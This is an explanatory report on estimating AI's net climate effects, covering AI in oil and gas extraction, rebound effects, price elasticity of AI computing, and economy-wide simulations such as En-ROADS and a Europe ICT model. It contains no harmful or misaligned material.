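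The IEA's estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes and Stern and colleagues' estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion are compatible because they mostly cover different sectors. The IEA counted factories, lorries, ships, aircraft and buildings, while Stern and colleagues counted food and power generation. Cars are the only large overlap. The IEA also excluded new discoveries, which Stern and colleagues' estimates for food and batteries depend on, and its figure covers only CO2, so it leaves out methane from cattle.

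Adding the two estimates together would count some emissions cuts twice, though. Two thirds of the IEA's industrial savings come from using less electricity, and each unit of electricity saved avoids fewer emissions if AI also makes the grid cleaner, as Stern and colleagues expect.

### Oil, mining and advertising

Neither total includes the applications that Kunkel and colleagues call "AI against sustainability". The same formula applies to these, with an increase per use in place of a saving, but analysts have spent much less effort estimating its inputs.

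The best figures are for oil and gas. Kunkel and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which AI and other digital tools cut the cost of finding and extracting oil and gas by 10–20%. They also cite an input-output study in which the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas in 2022 as in renewable and nuclear energy. That ratio covers all digital technology, not just AI, and doesn't show how much extra oil was extracted.

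Other estimates are larger. According to the IET, a professional body for engineers, Goldman Sachs expects AI to cut the cost of drilling new wells in the United States by roughly 30% and to raise recoverable oil reserves there by 8–20%. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks AI tools could give the industry access to another 470 billion barrels from existing fields worldwide. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of CO2, so burning all of this oil would release around 200 billion tonnes. However, companies would take decades to extract it, and some of it would replace oil from elsewhere. These forecasts of what AI could do have the same weakness as the forecasts of savings.

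AI can also reduce the oil industry's own emissions. The IEA's examples include satellite systems that find methane leaks so that operators can repair them sooner. An assessor should look at what each system does, because an oil company may buy a leak detector and a drilling planner together.

In mining, Kunkel and colleagues point to AI systems that could extend deep-sea mining by cutting costs and finding more deposits. This could harm or help the climate, because batteries and wind turbines also need metals. Damage to the seabed should be assessed separately.

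Kunkel and colleagues give no figure for targeted advertising, and it would be hard to produce one. If a better advert persuades someone to buy one brand of shoes instead of another, emissions hardly change. The harm comes from purchases that nobody would otherwise have made, and an advertiser's sales data don't distinguish these from brand switches. But advertising is a very common commercial use of AI, so a small increase in consumption could outweigh many savings elsewhere.

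### A study of AI in fossil fuels and renewables

In August 2026 the journal *npj Climate Action* published one of the first estimates of how AI in fossil-fuel production affects global emissions. This account relies on two press reports, Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* and Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. Will and Holly Alpine, who led the study, are former Microsoft employees who now run the Enabled Emissions Campaign, a non-profit that wants technology companies held accountable for their work with oil producers. They worked with researchers from Purdue University and an independent researcher.

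The team used a computer model of the world economy that estimates how a change in one industry spreads to others through prices and demand. They gathered data and forecasts on how AI affects the fossil-fuel and renewable energy industries and turned them into "productivity shocks", assumed improvements in how much each industry produces from the same inputs. They varied AI adoption from none to heavy use and fitted the model to the IEA's projections for 2035.

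Across 64 scenarios, the net increase was 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, or 1.2–4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024. Holly Alpine told Axios that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI brought no productivity gain in fossil fuels. To keep emissions flat, AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as it improves oil and gas. This is probably because fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, so an equal percentage gain produces far more extra energy there. Solar and wind power are also already cheap, and Stern and colleagues expected AI to do little to speed up their adoption.

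The researchers chose the inputs for the 64 scenarios, so a rise in emissions isn't nearly certain just because nearly all the scenarios show one. If renewables can offset a fossil fuel gain by gaining four to five times as much, and emissions never fell when there was any fossil gain, then no scenario gave renewables an advantage that large. Whether such an advantage is realistic depends on the gains assumed. The 20% increase in solar and wind output that Stern and colleagues allow for would roughly offset a fossil gain of 4–5%, but not one of 10–20%, the size of the cost cuts that Kunkel and colleagues cite.

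The study also leaves out possible benefits. Axios reports that the model doesn't estimate breakthroughs in clean technology, such as fusion or long-duration energy storage. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who advised the team, said he didn't know how anyone could anticipate and model them. The press reports describe productivity gains only in fossil fuels and renewables, so the net rise apparently doesn't account for the fuel savings from AI in factories, vehicles and buildings that the IEA estimated.

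The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main American trade group, replied that companies are producing more energy while reducing emissions through better technology and practices. That may be true of emissions from wells and pipelines, but it doesn't address the study's main point, because most of the emissions from oil come from customers burning it.

Both press reports compare the increase with data-centre emissions, and Axios puts it at 3 to 13 times as large. But this compares a model fitted to 2035 with data centres today. The increase would still be 1.3 to 5 times the 350 million tonnes that the IEA expects from data centres in 2035.

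Subtracting this rise from the savings that Stern and colleagues found, to get a net benefit of 1.4 billion tonnes or more, would count the gains in renewable energy twice. The fossil-fuel study has already deducted those gains, which also make up 1.8 billion tonnes of Stern and colleagues' total.

### Why another model found almost no effect

Wilson and colleagues also tested cheaper extraction when they modelled the effects of digital technology on energy use. They used MESSAGEiX, an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, the energy system and the climate to explore long-term scenarios. In one version they cut the cost of extracting unconventional reserves, such as shale oil, by 10%. In a stronger version they also made conventional reserves 3% larger. The effects up to 2050 were so small that the team left these changes out of its final scenarios.

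This is partly because they tested a smaller change. The 10% applied only to unconventional reserves, and the 3% is well below the 8–20% that Goldman Sachs expects in the United States. Companies also have large reserves already, so finding a little more may make no difference until after 2050.

Extraction is also only part of what a driver pays for fuel, along with refining, transport and tax, so cheaper extraction can have little effect on how much fuel people use. According to the IEA's 2025 report, if the price of crude oil fell by 10 dollars a barrel, petrol, diesel and similar products would become 2–11% cheaper, depending on the region. People buy only 0.1–0.3% more fuel for each 1% cut in price. The agency estimates that global emissions would rise by the amount 20 million cars emit, which is 40 to 100 million tonnes a year if each car emits two to five tonnes.

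The lowest figure in the fossil-fuel study is about five to 12 times as large, so an oil price fall of that size can't account for it. The model must include other effects, such as cheaper gas, a stronger response over the years as people buy bigger cars, or growth in other industries that use the fuel. Some of these are plausible, but the press reports don't give enough detail to tell which matter.

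The two kinds of model also work differently. MESSAGEiX represents energy technologies in detail, whereas the model in the fossil-fuel study simulates prices and demand across the whole economy. Wilson and colleagues write that nobody has yet reconciled models of the wider economy with detailed ones like theirs. A model that mostly takes demand for heating and transport as given will show a smaller response to cheap oil than one in which cheap oil makes the whole economy grow.

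The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Wilson and colleagues give no figure for "marginal", and a 1% rise in emissions might well qualify when compared with scenarios in which the world's electricity supply in 2050 differs by a factor of about two. A 1% rise would be close to the bottom of the other study's range, though far from the top.

The obvious test is to run the same cost cuts through both models. Until someone does, an assessor has good grounds for saying that AI in oil and gas extraction tends to raise emissions, but should quote 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes only as one model's result and state the productivity gains used to produce it.

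## Tracing third-order effects on behaviour, lifestyle and economic structure

The two models of AI in oil production differ partly in how much more energy they assume people use when it becomes cheaper. The same uncertainty about how people respond arises wherever AI makes something cheaper, faster or easier, such as heating an office or crossing a city. There is good data on some of these responses, such as how developers react to the price of AI models, but little beyond plausible reasoning on others, such as changes in lifestyle.

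### Calculating rebound

Rebound is the share of an expected saving that never arrives:

**rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)**

In the office building, AI control cuts the energy needed for each unit of warmth by 10%, so the expected saving is 20 of the original 200 tonnes a year. If the occupants then use 2.8% more warmth, the building emits 200 × 0.9 × 1.028 = 185 tonnes. The actual saving is 15 tonnes, so the rebound is 1 − 15/20 = 25%. Subtracting the 3 tonnes for equipment and computing leaves a net saving of 12 tonnes.

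Backfire starts when rebound passes 100%. If AI cuts the energy per unit of service by a share *e*, use can grow by *e*/(1 − *e*) before the saving is gone (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*). In the office, where each unit of warmth takes 10% less energy, that happens when occupants use about 11% more warmth (0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1).

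| Cut in energy per unit of service | Growth in use that cancels the saving |
|---|---|
| 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| One third | 50% |
| 60% | 150% |
| 99% | 9,900%, or 100 times the original use |

Writers sometimes report the growth in use when readers expect the share of the saving that was lost. A 25% rebound in the office means that occupants use only 2.8% more warmth. If they used 25% more, emissions would rise to 225 tonnes.

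### Cheaper computing and the demand for AI

In a direct rebound, people use more of something because it has become cheaper. The best-known example comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that British industry burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Economists call such an increase in total use caused by greater efficiency Jevons' paradox.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply the idea to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. They respond to common reassurances such as the prediction by Patterson and co-authors that the carbon footprint of training AI models "will plateau, then shrink". They argue that efficiency lowers the cost of computing, which encourages new uses and larger models. AI companies earn money by growing, so they have little reason to turn efficiency gains into lower total use. Efficiency alone therefore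 can't guarantee a smaller footprint.

Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although the chips had become more efficient. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with relatively little computing, but the model uses more energy per answer because it generates long chains of reasoning.

These examples show that efficiency and use rose together, but use could also have risen simply because AI became more useful. Rottenberg and colleagues' data-centre figures, which imply that the energy needed per unit of work fell by 61–73% between 2015 and 2022, have the same limitation.

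Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They note that warnings about computing's energy use during the dot-com boom proved wrong because efficiency improved so much, and they cite the economist Steve Sorrell's criticism that Jevons' paradox oversimplifies the links between efficiency, growth and behaviour. Their case against relying on efficiency seems sound, but they have not shown that AI is backfiring.

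Price elasticity is a better test of whether more efficient computing increases total energy use. It is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of computing falls in proportion to the energy it needs, total energy use rises only when the elasticity is above 1.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the elasticity in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* using sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. Several companies often sell the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could compare daily sales of an identical product. They allowed for differences in speed, delay and the length of text each seller accepts.

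A simple comparison gave a price elasticity of 0.55. Allowing for differences in quality between models raised it to 1.08, and comparing only sellers of the same model on the same day gave 1.11. Neither of the last two figures clearly differs from 1, given the margins of error. They also overstate the response of the whole market, because a customer who switches to a cheaper seller raises that seller's sales without using any more AI. OpenRouter's software makes this switch automatically for some customers. Demirer and colleagues therefore interpret their results as evidence against Jevons' paradox in the short run.

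Other estimates are mostly lower. Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI*, compared models on the same marketplace and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This probably understates the effect of price, because expensive models are often better. They also found that use of some cheap, capable models soared, which they call some evidence of Jevons' paradox, but they did not test the cause. For cloud computing in general, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 from 2013 and newer ones between about 0.5 and 0.94.

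With an elasticity of 0.5, halving both the price and the energy per unit of computing would raise computing use by 41%. Energy use would then fall by 29% instead of 50%, a large rebound but not a backfire.

Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that companies' spending on direct access to generative models grew from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. With an elasticity below 1, falling prices alone would have reduced spending, so something else must have driven most of the growth, such as better models or companies belatedly adopting them.

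Efficiency may still have contributed in a way that doesn't show up in short-run price data. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price that customers paid per token stayed fairly constant because they moved to better models, so part of the gain went into more capable AI instead of smaller bills. Similarly, Meta's engineers reported in 2022 that the company's electricity demand for AI kept rising because efficiency had stimulated new uses. Demirer and colleagues leave open whether Jevons' paradox holds over longer periods.

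### Where demand might saturate

Demand for warmth has a natural limit, since few people want an office at 28°C. Demand for AI answers is also limited if a person has to read them. Google's median prompt used 33 times less energy after a year, but each user is unlikely to type 33 times as many questions.

AI agents weaken that limit, because software reads most of the text they produce. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the average request from coding agents grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the quality-adjusted price fell. The lower price may not have caused the growth. Developers send harder jobs to more capable models, and the study's estimates of the effect of a lower price ranged from a slight increase in token use to a slight decrease. Nobody yet knows where demand from agents would level off.

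*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) adds that hardware efficiency and data-centre overhead are approaching physical limits, after which energy use would follow demand more closely. If so, rebound would matter less because there would be fewer efficiency gains for it to offset, and growth in use would matter more.

### Saved money, time and skill

In an indirect rebound, people spend the money they save on something else. Suppose the office's 15 tonnes correspond to €4,500 worth of gas (an invented but realistic price). If the owner spends that money on things that emit 0.3 kg of CO2e per euro, this adds 1.35 tonnes and raises total rebound from 25% to 32%. If the owner spends it on flights at 1 kg per euro, total rebound is about 48%. If the AI subscription costs €4,500 a year, the owner has no savings left to spend.

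Luccioni and colleagues also count smart speakers, kitchen appliances and phones replaced to get new AI features as indirect rebound. Apple's AI features, for example, ran only on its most recent iPhones. People who replace a phone for this reason aren't spending money saved through efficiency, so the effect is closer to obsolescence of the old phone. An assessor who calculates indirect rebound from household budgets would miss it.

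AI can also save time, and the effect on emissions depends on how people use it. Someone whose robot vacuums the floor might read a book or drive to a shopping centre. Luccioni and colleagues cite early work by Ertel and Bonenberger, who found that automating chores and office work raises resource use overall. They contrast it with Google's finding that AI-assisted navigation in Google Maps cuts emissions by 3.4% on average. The findings concern different activities, so they could both be right. However, drivers would cancel the navigation saving if quicker trips led them to travel 3.5% further.

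A skill rebound occurs when a tool lets people do something that used to take training. Tomlinson and co-authors estimated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e per page than a human writer, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image than a human illustrator. They said their estimates left out rebound. At the lower end of the image range, generating 310 images in place of one commissioned drawing cancels the saving. If the person would never have commissioned a drawing, every image adds to emissions.

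### Working, shopping and travelling differently

Earlier digital services give some idea of how large these responses can be. In Orange's comparison of teleworking in 2020 and 2022, which measured several of them together, home heating and other journeys cancelled 38% of the saving from reduced travel. The rebound was smaller than 38%, because those journeys include remaining commutes as well as new trips.

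The Orange study's two years are too short to show every effect of remote work. Luccioni and colleagues expect remote workers to want larger homes, which would raise emissions, and companies to need less office space, which would lower them. The study would have to run for much longer to show which change is larger.

Luccioni and colleagues describe how AI is likely to increase online shopping, but give no measurements. AI can reduce the fuel used per delivery and bring parcels sooner, which may encourage people to order more often. If route planning cuts fuel per parcel by 10%, about 11% more parcels would cancel the saving. Emissions also depend on whether customers stop driving to the shops, which researchers can't learn from a delivery company's records.

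Ride-hailing has produced a much larger response. He and colleagues cite measurements by the transport analyst Bruce Schaller showing that it increased vehicle miles by 50–150%. Some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and drivers travel without passengers between trips. To offset the extra driving, the cars would have to use 33–60% less energy per mile. Better matching of drivers and passengers is very unlikely to achieve this, though switching to electric cars might.

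Automated driving could have a similar effect, since a passenger can work or sleep on the way and needs no licence. In one projection that He and colleagues cite, it adds up to 60% to vehicle miles, which would cancel a cut in energy per mile of up to 37.5%. For ordinary road transport they give a long-run rebound of about 32%, so roughly two thirds of an expected fuel saving remains. They also state that no AI-specific estimates of rebound exist yet for commercial buildings, industry or transport.

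### Economic growth and shifts between industries

He and colleagues nevertheless modelled how widespread use of AI would affect US energy use. They used data on occupations to estimate how much of each sector's energy use is connected to work that AI could change. They then calculated the result for 10,000 random combinations of efficiency gains and increases in activity, each drawn from an assumed range.

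At full adoption, the middle estimate is that annual energy use, counting all fuels, falls by about 64 TWh in commercial buildings and rises by 366 TWh in industry and 328 TWh in transport. The net increase is about 630 TWh, compared with the 176 TWh of electricity that American data centres used in 2023. A more conservative treatment of the published rebound figures halves the increase.

Energy use fell in commercial buildings in 88% of the combinations and rose in industry and transport in more than 99%, but the researchers' assumptions about demand largely decided the direction in each sector. The model multiplies the basic increase in activity by 0.3–0.7 for commercial buildings and by 1.5–2.5 for industry and transport, and energy use starts to rise when the multiplier passes roughly 0.8. He and colleagues say that the percentages are not probabilities.

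An increase in energy use means a rebound above 100%, far more than the 32% the study cites for roads. Some of the evidence for such large responses comes from ride-hailing and automated cars, which mostly carry passengers, whereas the model covers commercial transport such as freight. The difference between sectors is plausible, because offices need only so much heat and cheaper freight can prompt more trade. The totals are best treated as a scenario, because by the study's own measure AI affected less than 1% of work in industry and transport.

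Historical evidence links digital technology to economy-wide growth. In *From twin transition to twice the burden?*, Hambye-Verbrugghen, Bianchini and colleagues (2025) found that economic growth was the main driver of changes in energy use in 31 high-income countries between 1971 and 2019, ahead of shifts between industries and technical improvement. Digitalisation alone did not fully explain the trends, but it was strongly associated with growth in the most digital industries.

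That association doesn't show that computers caused the growth, and the data end before generative AI. If AI does speed up growth, it will probably raise energy use through the same channel, with rebound extending far beyond the activity that became more efficient. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a model of Spain by Guerra and Sancho in which economy-wide rebound eventually cancels 87% of the energy saving expected from a 5% gain in efficiency. Any estimate of the warming caused by faster growth would also depend on assumptions about the energy supply.

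Growth can also move towards activities that use fewer materials. Luccioni and colleagues mention streaming in place of DVDs, digital navigation in place of paper maps, and AI-generated answers in place of encyclopaedias. They think such replacements probably help the environment but say researchers seldom compare the old and new options directly.

The e-reader is a rare case where such an effect has been quantified. A life cycle assessment that Luccioni and colleagues cite found that one Kindle caused as much CO2 as 115 printed books. Someone who would otherwise have bought 20 new books a year needs almost six years to break even, and someone who used to borrow books from a library needs much longer. The figure is over a decade old, but the method, which requires counting the goods that people actually stopped buying, also suits AI services.

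Demand from AI companies can help finance clean power. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google accounted for almost 30% of the renewable electricity that companies worldwide bought through long-term contracts in 2020. These contracts make it less risky to build wind and solar farms, and other customers can use the surplus power. However, the contracts add clean power only if the farms would not have been built without them, and the 2020 figure covers everything these companies do, not just AI.

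### New habits and lock-in

Advertising may change habits more than any other common use of AI. Luccioni and colleagues put revenue from AI-targeted advertising at $36 billion in 2024 and cite a 2013 estimate that recommendations generate almost a third of Amazon's sales. Neither figure measures how much more people bought as a result. Purchases that an advert directly prompts are second-order effects, while a lasting habit of buying more would be a third-order effect, which nobody seems to have measured.

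In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) describe how AI-driven consumption could reinforce itself. Companies use AI to sell more, consumption rises, and the companies invest part of the profit in better AI for selling. Each step is plausible, but the expert assessment gives no estimate of how large the effect is. Its evidence comes from a selective literature review and six interviews, two for each of its three case studies. The researchers deliberately focused on risks, which they acknowledge may look pessimistic, and say that the interviews only illustrate their framework of conditions, mechanisms and impacts.

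Rebound has been called one of the best-supported mechanisms, but several of the publications cited for this, including one by Luccioni and colleagues, mostly argue that rebound is likely rather than measure it. An assessor who counts citations could easily mistake them for a large body of independent evidence.

The interviews are more informative about motives. An expert on waste-sorting robots said that some customers simply compare the cost of the machines with that of human labour and buy if the investment pays for itself within about two years. Companies that adopt AI to save money will presumably use the savings to expand if that is profitable. An expert on food security expected this in farming, where higher efficiency could encourage unsustainable overproduction.

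Schön and colleagues also examine path dependency, where past decisions make some later choices more expensive, and lock-in, where they rule out alternatives. Infrastructure is the most obvious source, because data centres, pipelines and power lines last for decades. One interviewee had seen the first cases of data centres seeking a direct connection to the gas supply, which would make them major customers for fossil fuels. The same interviewee compared AI in oil production to fracking, which gave companies access to previously inaccessible resources and could keep them competitive for longer.

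Routines built around AI can be hard to change. Farmers who rely on AI advice may forget traditional techniques and struggle if the service disappears. Training courses and industry standards that assume very large models can make it harder to choose smaller ones, even when they would do the job.

Even a short delay in insulating the office building can outweigh several years of the AI's savings. Suppose insulation would halve the building's original emissions to 100 tonnes a year, but the owner postpones it because AI control has already made heating cheaper. The building then emits 185 tonnes a year, so each year of delay adds 85 tonnes, nearly six times what the AI saves in a year. Whether to count this against the AI depends on whether the owner would have insulated without it, which is hard to establish even by asking.

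Automated cars could lock people into relying on cars. If people accept longer commutes because they can sleep on the way, developers may build homes further from city centres, and towns may cut bus services that few people use. People who then wanted to drive less would find it difficult. This has not happened yet, and shared automated minibuses could instead make it easier to live without a car.

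### Why measurement is hardest here

Researchers can often estimate second-order effects by comparing buildings with and without AI. Such comparisons are seldom possible for third-order effects, because chatbots and AI-targeted advertising became available almost everywhere at about the same time. People who avoid AI are a poor comparison group, since they probably differ from users in age, income and work.

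Behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Between 2020 and 2022, a pandemic and a jump in energy prices changed how people worked, travelled and heated their homes. A researcher who studied those years might credit AI with a fall in driving that high fuel prices caused.

The slowest effects are probably also the most lasting. Occupants may turn up the heating within a week, but changes in where people live take decades. By the time researchers can observe these changes, the AI systems that started them will be long out of date.

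Even rebound in a single building is easy to misjudge, because the formula depends on the expected saving. Suppose the supplier promised a 10% cut but the controller achieves only 7.5%. The building saves 15 tonnes instead of 20, as in the first example, although nobody has changed the temperature. To distinguish rebound from an exaggerated promise, the assessor has to measure how warm people keep the building as well as how much gas it uses.

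Better study designs are possible. Automated taxis reach cities in different years, so researchers can compare traffic in cities that have them with traffic in similar cities that don't yet. A randomised trial of AI-controlled heating would also reveal rebound if it recorded indoor temperatures for several winters. For whole industries, Luccioni and colleagues recommend documenting environmental impacts before AI spreads further, then tracking how they change.

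He and colleagues want statistical agencies to add questions about AI to their regular surveys of energy use in buildings, factories and freight. The American building and factory surveys they used date from 2018, so those surveys could provide a baseline from before the AI boom. Researchers would still have to separate the effects of AI from the effects of the pandemic and the energy prices that followed.

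## Estimating third-order effects with economy-wide models

Nobody can observe the same economy both with and without AI, so researchers simulate both. They build a model that includes assumptions about how AI affects prices, travel and output, run it with and without those assumptions, and treat the difference as AI's effect.

Economy-wide models make assumptions explicit, so other researchers can change one and see how the results change. They also let effects influence one another. For example, cheaper travel puts more cars on the road, congestion then slows everyone down, and some people go back to the train. Following many such feedback loops at once is very hard without a computer. But researchers calculate the economy both with and without the change being studied, rather than observing it, so comparing the two can't reveal a mistake that both share.

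A short formula helps in comparing the models:

**emissions = GDP × energy per unit of GDP × emissions per unit of energy**

GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. If AI makes the economy 25% larger and nothing else changes, emissions also rise by 25%. To cancel that rise, AI would have to cut energy per unit of GDP by 20%. Researchers differ in which of the three terms (GDP, energy per unit of GDP, and emissions per unit of energy) they let AI change. A model that holds GDP fixed can't show emissions from faster growth, while one that lets only GDP change can't show emissions savings from more efficient energy use or cleaner energy.

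### A simulation of Europe up to 2020

Hilty and colleagues used system dynamics to estimate how ICT would change environmental indicators in the EU between 2000 and 2020. System dynamics represents a system as quantities linked by feedback loops and calculates how they change over time. It became famous through *The Limits to Growth*, a report whose model simulated the world's population, industry, resources, agriculture and pollution from 1900 to 2100. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) considers a newer version of that model as a tool for studying data centres.

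Hilty and colleagues picked eight kinds of ICT application, such as teleworking, intelligent transport systems and heating control, and described how they affect energy, transport, goods and waste. The finished model had more than 3,000 equations. The team admits that this made it nearly useless for discussing their ideas with others, which had been one of its purposes.

They ran the model in three scenarios with different politics and attitudes. In "Government First", for example, the state intervenes more and fossil energy becomes much more expensive. They ran a best, an average and a worst case for the uncertain inputs in each scenario, then repeated all nine runs with ICT frozen at its 2000 level. GDP and population were inputs, so ICT could not make the economy grow faster in the model.

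Comparing each run with its frozen twin gives the effect of ICT in 2020. The percentages below are calculated from the team's published results:

| Indicator | Average case in the three scenarios | All nine cases |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | −7% to −1% | −15% to +3% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | −8% to −2% | −17% to +3% |
| Material use | −14% to −4% | −26% to 0% |
| Freight transport | −2% to +27% | −17% to +32% |
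| Passenger transport | +2% to +4% | 0% to +4% |

ICT's net effects on energy and emissions were small mainly because large effects cancelled each other out. ICT saved energy in heating and factories, but it also made transport faster and cheaper, which increased traffic. Hilty and colleagues therefore recommended separate environmental policies for helpful and harmful applications rather than a single ICT policy.

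The rebound in transport was strong because the team assumed that competition forces hauliers to pass on lower costs and that passengers travel more when journeys take less time. They used published price and time elasticities to set the size of both responses. The rebound is therefore a reasonable projection from earlier evidence about transport, but the simulation adds no new evidence that it happens.

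To the researchers' surprise, ICT increased passenger transport overall but avoided 10–19% of the car traffic expected in 2020. This was because people could use ICT to work or amuse themselves on trains and buses but not while driving. Self-driving cars would remove this advantage of public transport.

### How well did the simulation do?

To check the model, the team held a workshop where ten experts estimated the indicators for 2020 before they saw its results. For the "Technocracy" scenario, the experts expected energy use to reach 130–200% of its level in 2000, and the model gave 129%. They expected freight to reach 160–300%, and the model gave 233%. The workshop also led the team to correct errors in the calculations for freight and electronic waste.

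Europe's energy use did not grow between 2000 and 2020. The pandemic lowered the 2020 figure, but use had come nowhere near a 30% rise before then either. The outcome is within the model's full range, from a 17% fall to a 37% rise, but a range that wide would include most plausible outcomes. The experts' agreement with the model was weak evidence of its accuracy, since both estimates were too high for this scenario.

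Much of the error probably came from overestimating GDP growth. Dividing the model's energy use by its energy per unit of GDP suggests that "Technocracy" assumed an economy about two thirds larger by 2020. Europe grew far more slowly, partly because of the 2008 financial crisis. Hilty and colleagues had warned readers not to treat the indicators as forecasts and considered the relative effect of ICT more robust.

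Nobody can check that relative effect directly, because ICT in Europe did not stay at its 2000 level. The historical work by Hambye-Verbrugghen and colleagues covers most of the same period, but it explains past changes in energy use and does not compare them with a scenario in which ICT had stayed at that level. It does support the simulation's finding that indicators fell in absolute terms mainly in the "Government First" scenario, which assumed weak economic growth.

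### A larger economy in a climate simulator

*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) centres on growth. Its framework is now part of En-ROADS, a free climate simulator that MIT Sloan developed with the non-profit Climate Interactive. Users move sliders for policies and assumptions, and the simulator calculates energy use, emissions and temperature up to 2100.

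Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* describes a model in which computing expands as people find new uses for it and as its cost falls, while data centres become more efficient with experience. With one possible setting, each doubling of capacity cuts the energy needed per unit of computing by 20%. In the standard scenario, data centres' electricity use grows from about 810 TWh in 2026 to nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100. The 2026 figure is two thirds higher than the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025.

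MIT Sloan puts the resulting warming at "perhaps" 0.1°C by 2100. That estimate covers all data centres, not only those that run AI, and it looks high. In the standard scenario, data centres' emissions rise from 0.4 to 1.25 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Even if they emitted 1.25 billion tonnes every year from now on, the total by 2100 would be under 95 billion tonnes. This would cause roughly 0.04°C of warming, based on the UN climate panel's central estimate of about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. The published figure may be rounded up, or may allow for faster growth in computing.

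In the simulator, cutting AI's energy use per task to a quarter barely reduces warming, partly because cheaper computing attracts more use. Even if use did not grow, the cut could avoid at most the warming that data centres cause.

The larger effect comes from the rest of the economy. If AI eventually makes world output 25% larger, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C because factories, homes and vehicles use more energy, most of it unrelated to computing. Sterman and Turliuk call this an indirect rebound, extending the term from a single budget to the whole economy.

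En-ROADS does not directly link AI to cleaner technology. Walsh's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* describes a test in which Sterman assumed that AI halves the cost of new nuclear plants. In the model, nuclear power grew much faster, but it displaced renewables as well as coal and gas, and the climate benefit was negligible. The test covers only one technology. Cheaper emissions-free steel, for instance, would not compete with solar power in the same way.

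The simulator also leaves out AI's help to oil and gas producers. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs* suggest representing this effect by making fossil fuels cheaper. Data centres in the simulator run entirely on grid electricity, so it omits their own gas turbines as well.

### The carbon debt

Sterman and Turliuk also use the simulator to argue that AI causes emissions now, while the technologies it may help to invent take years to get from the laboratory to wide use. They call the emissions that build up in the meantime a carbon debt.

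Suppose, as an invented example, that AI adds 0.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year for ten years and then reduces emissions by 1 billion tonnes a year, net of its own footprint. From the eleventh year, annual emissions are lower than they would have been without AI, but it takes five years of these reductions to offset the 5 billion tonnes added in the first ten. A company that reports a net saving in the twelfth year would be right about that year, but AI would still have increased total emissions since the start.

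Sterman and Turliuk write that "carbon neutrality does not imply climate neutrality". Warming depends mostly on the total CO2 emitted to date, so if AI eventually avoids as much CO2 as it added, the temperature should return to roughly where it would have been. But the ice that melted in the meantime will not refreeze for a very long time, and burned forests and lost crops are not recovered either. If emissions return to their old path without going below it, the added CO2 is never offset and the extra warming lasts for centuries.

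*Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget* explains that a tonne of CO2 emitted today immediately uses up part of the remaining carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit while staying within a temperature limit. Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports a study in which AI infrastructure adds nearly 3 billion tonnes of CO2 before savings from AI applications begin to outweigh its footprint.

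Three billion tonnes is less than one month of the world's current CO2 emissions and would cause about 0.001°C of warming. The debt becomes serious for the climate if it includes economic growth, because an extra 0.3°C corresponds to more than 600 billion tonnes, about 200 times as much. Anyone who quotes a carbon debt should therefore say whether it covers data centres or the whole economy.

### Testing the growth assumption

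The user chooses the 25% boost. Climate Interactive sets it to zero in the standard scenario because estimates vary so much. According to its *En-ROADS Technical Reference*, growth per person without the boost settles at 1.5% a year. If the 25% built up evenly until 2100, it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. That doesn't seem extreme, but it would have to continue for more than 70 years.

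The published growth estimates that Climate Interactive lists vary widely. The table below converts them to warming by scaling the simulator's result of 0.3°C for a 25% boost. This is only a rough guide, because the actual warming also depends on when the growth occurs. The percentages for Goldman Sachs and McKinsey assume a world economy of about $110 trillion.

| Source of the estimate | Boost from AI | Share of output | Approximate extra warming by 2100 |
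|---|---|---|---|
| The economist Daron Acemoglu, United States only | – | 0.7% within ten years | 0.01°C |
| Goldman Sachs | $7 trillion within ten years | 6% | 0.08°C |
| McKinsey | $17–27 trillion a year | 16–24% | 0.2–0.3°C |
| MIT Sloan's example | – | 25% eventually | 0.3°C |

By this scaling, growth causes more warming than data centres only if AI makes the economy more than about 8% larger, assuming data centres cause 0.1°C of warming, or about 3% larger if they cause 0.04°C. Acemoglu's estimate dates from 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now, so a boost of several per cent by 2100 seems quite likely. The exact figure of 0.3°C is illustrative.

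*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, by Ye, Tol and Wang, goes further by calculating growth inside the model. They added an AI industry to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and climate. Each year, a planner in the model decides how much to consume, invest in AI and invest elsewhere. More AI shifts work from people to machines and raises productivity, although new ideas become harder to find.

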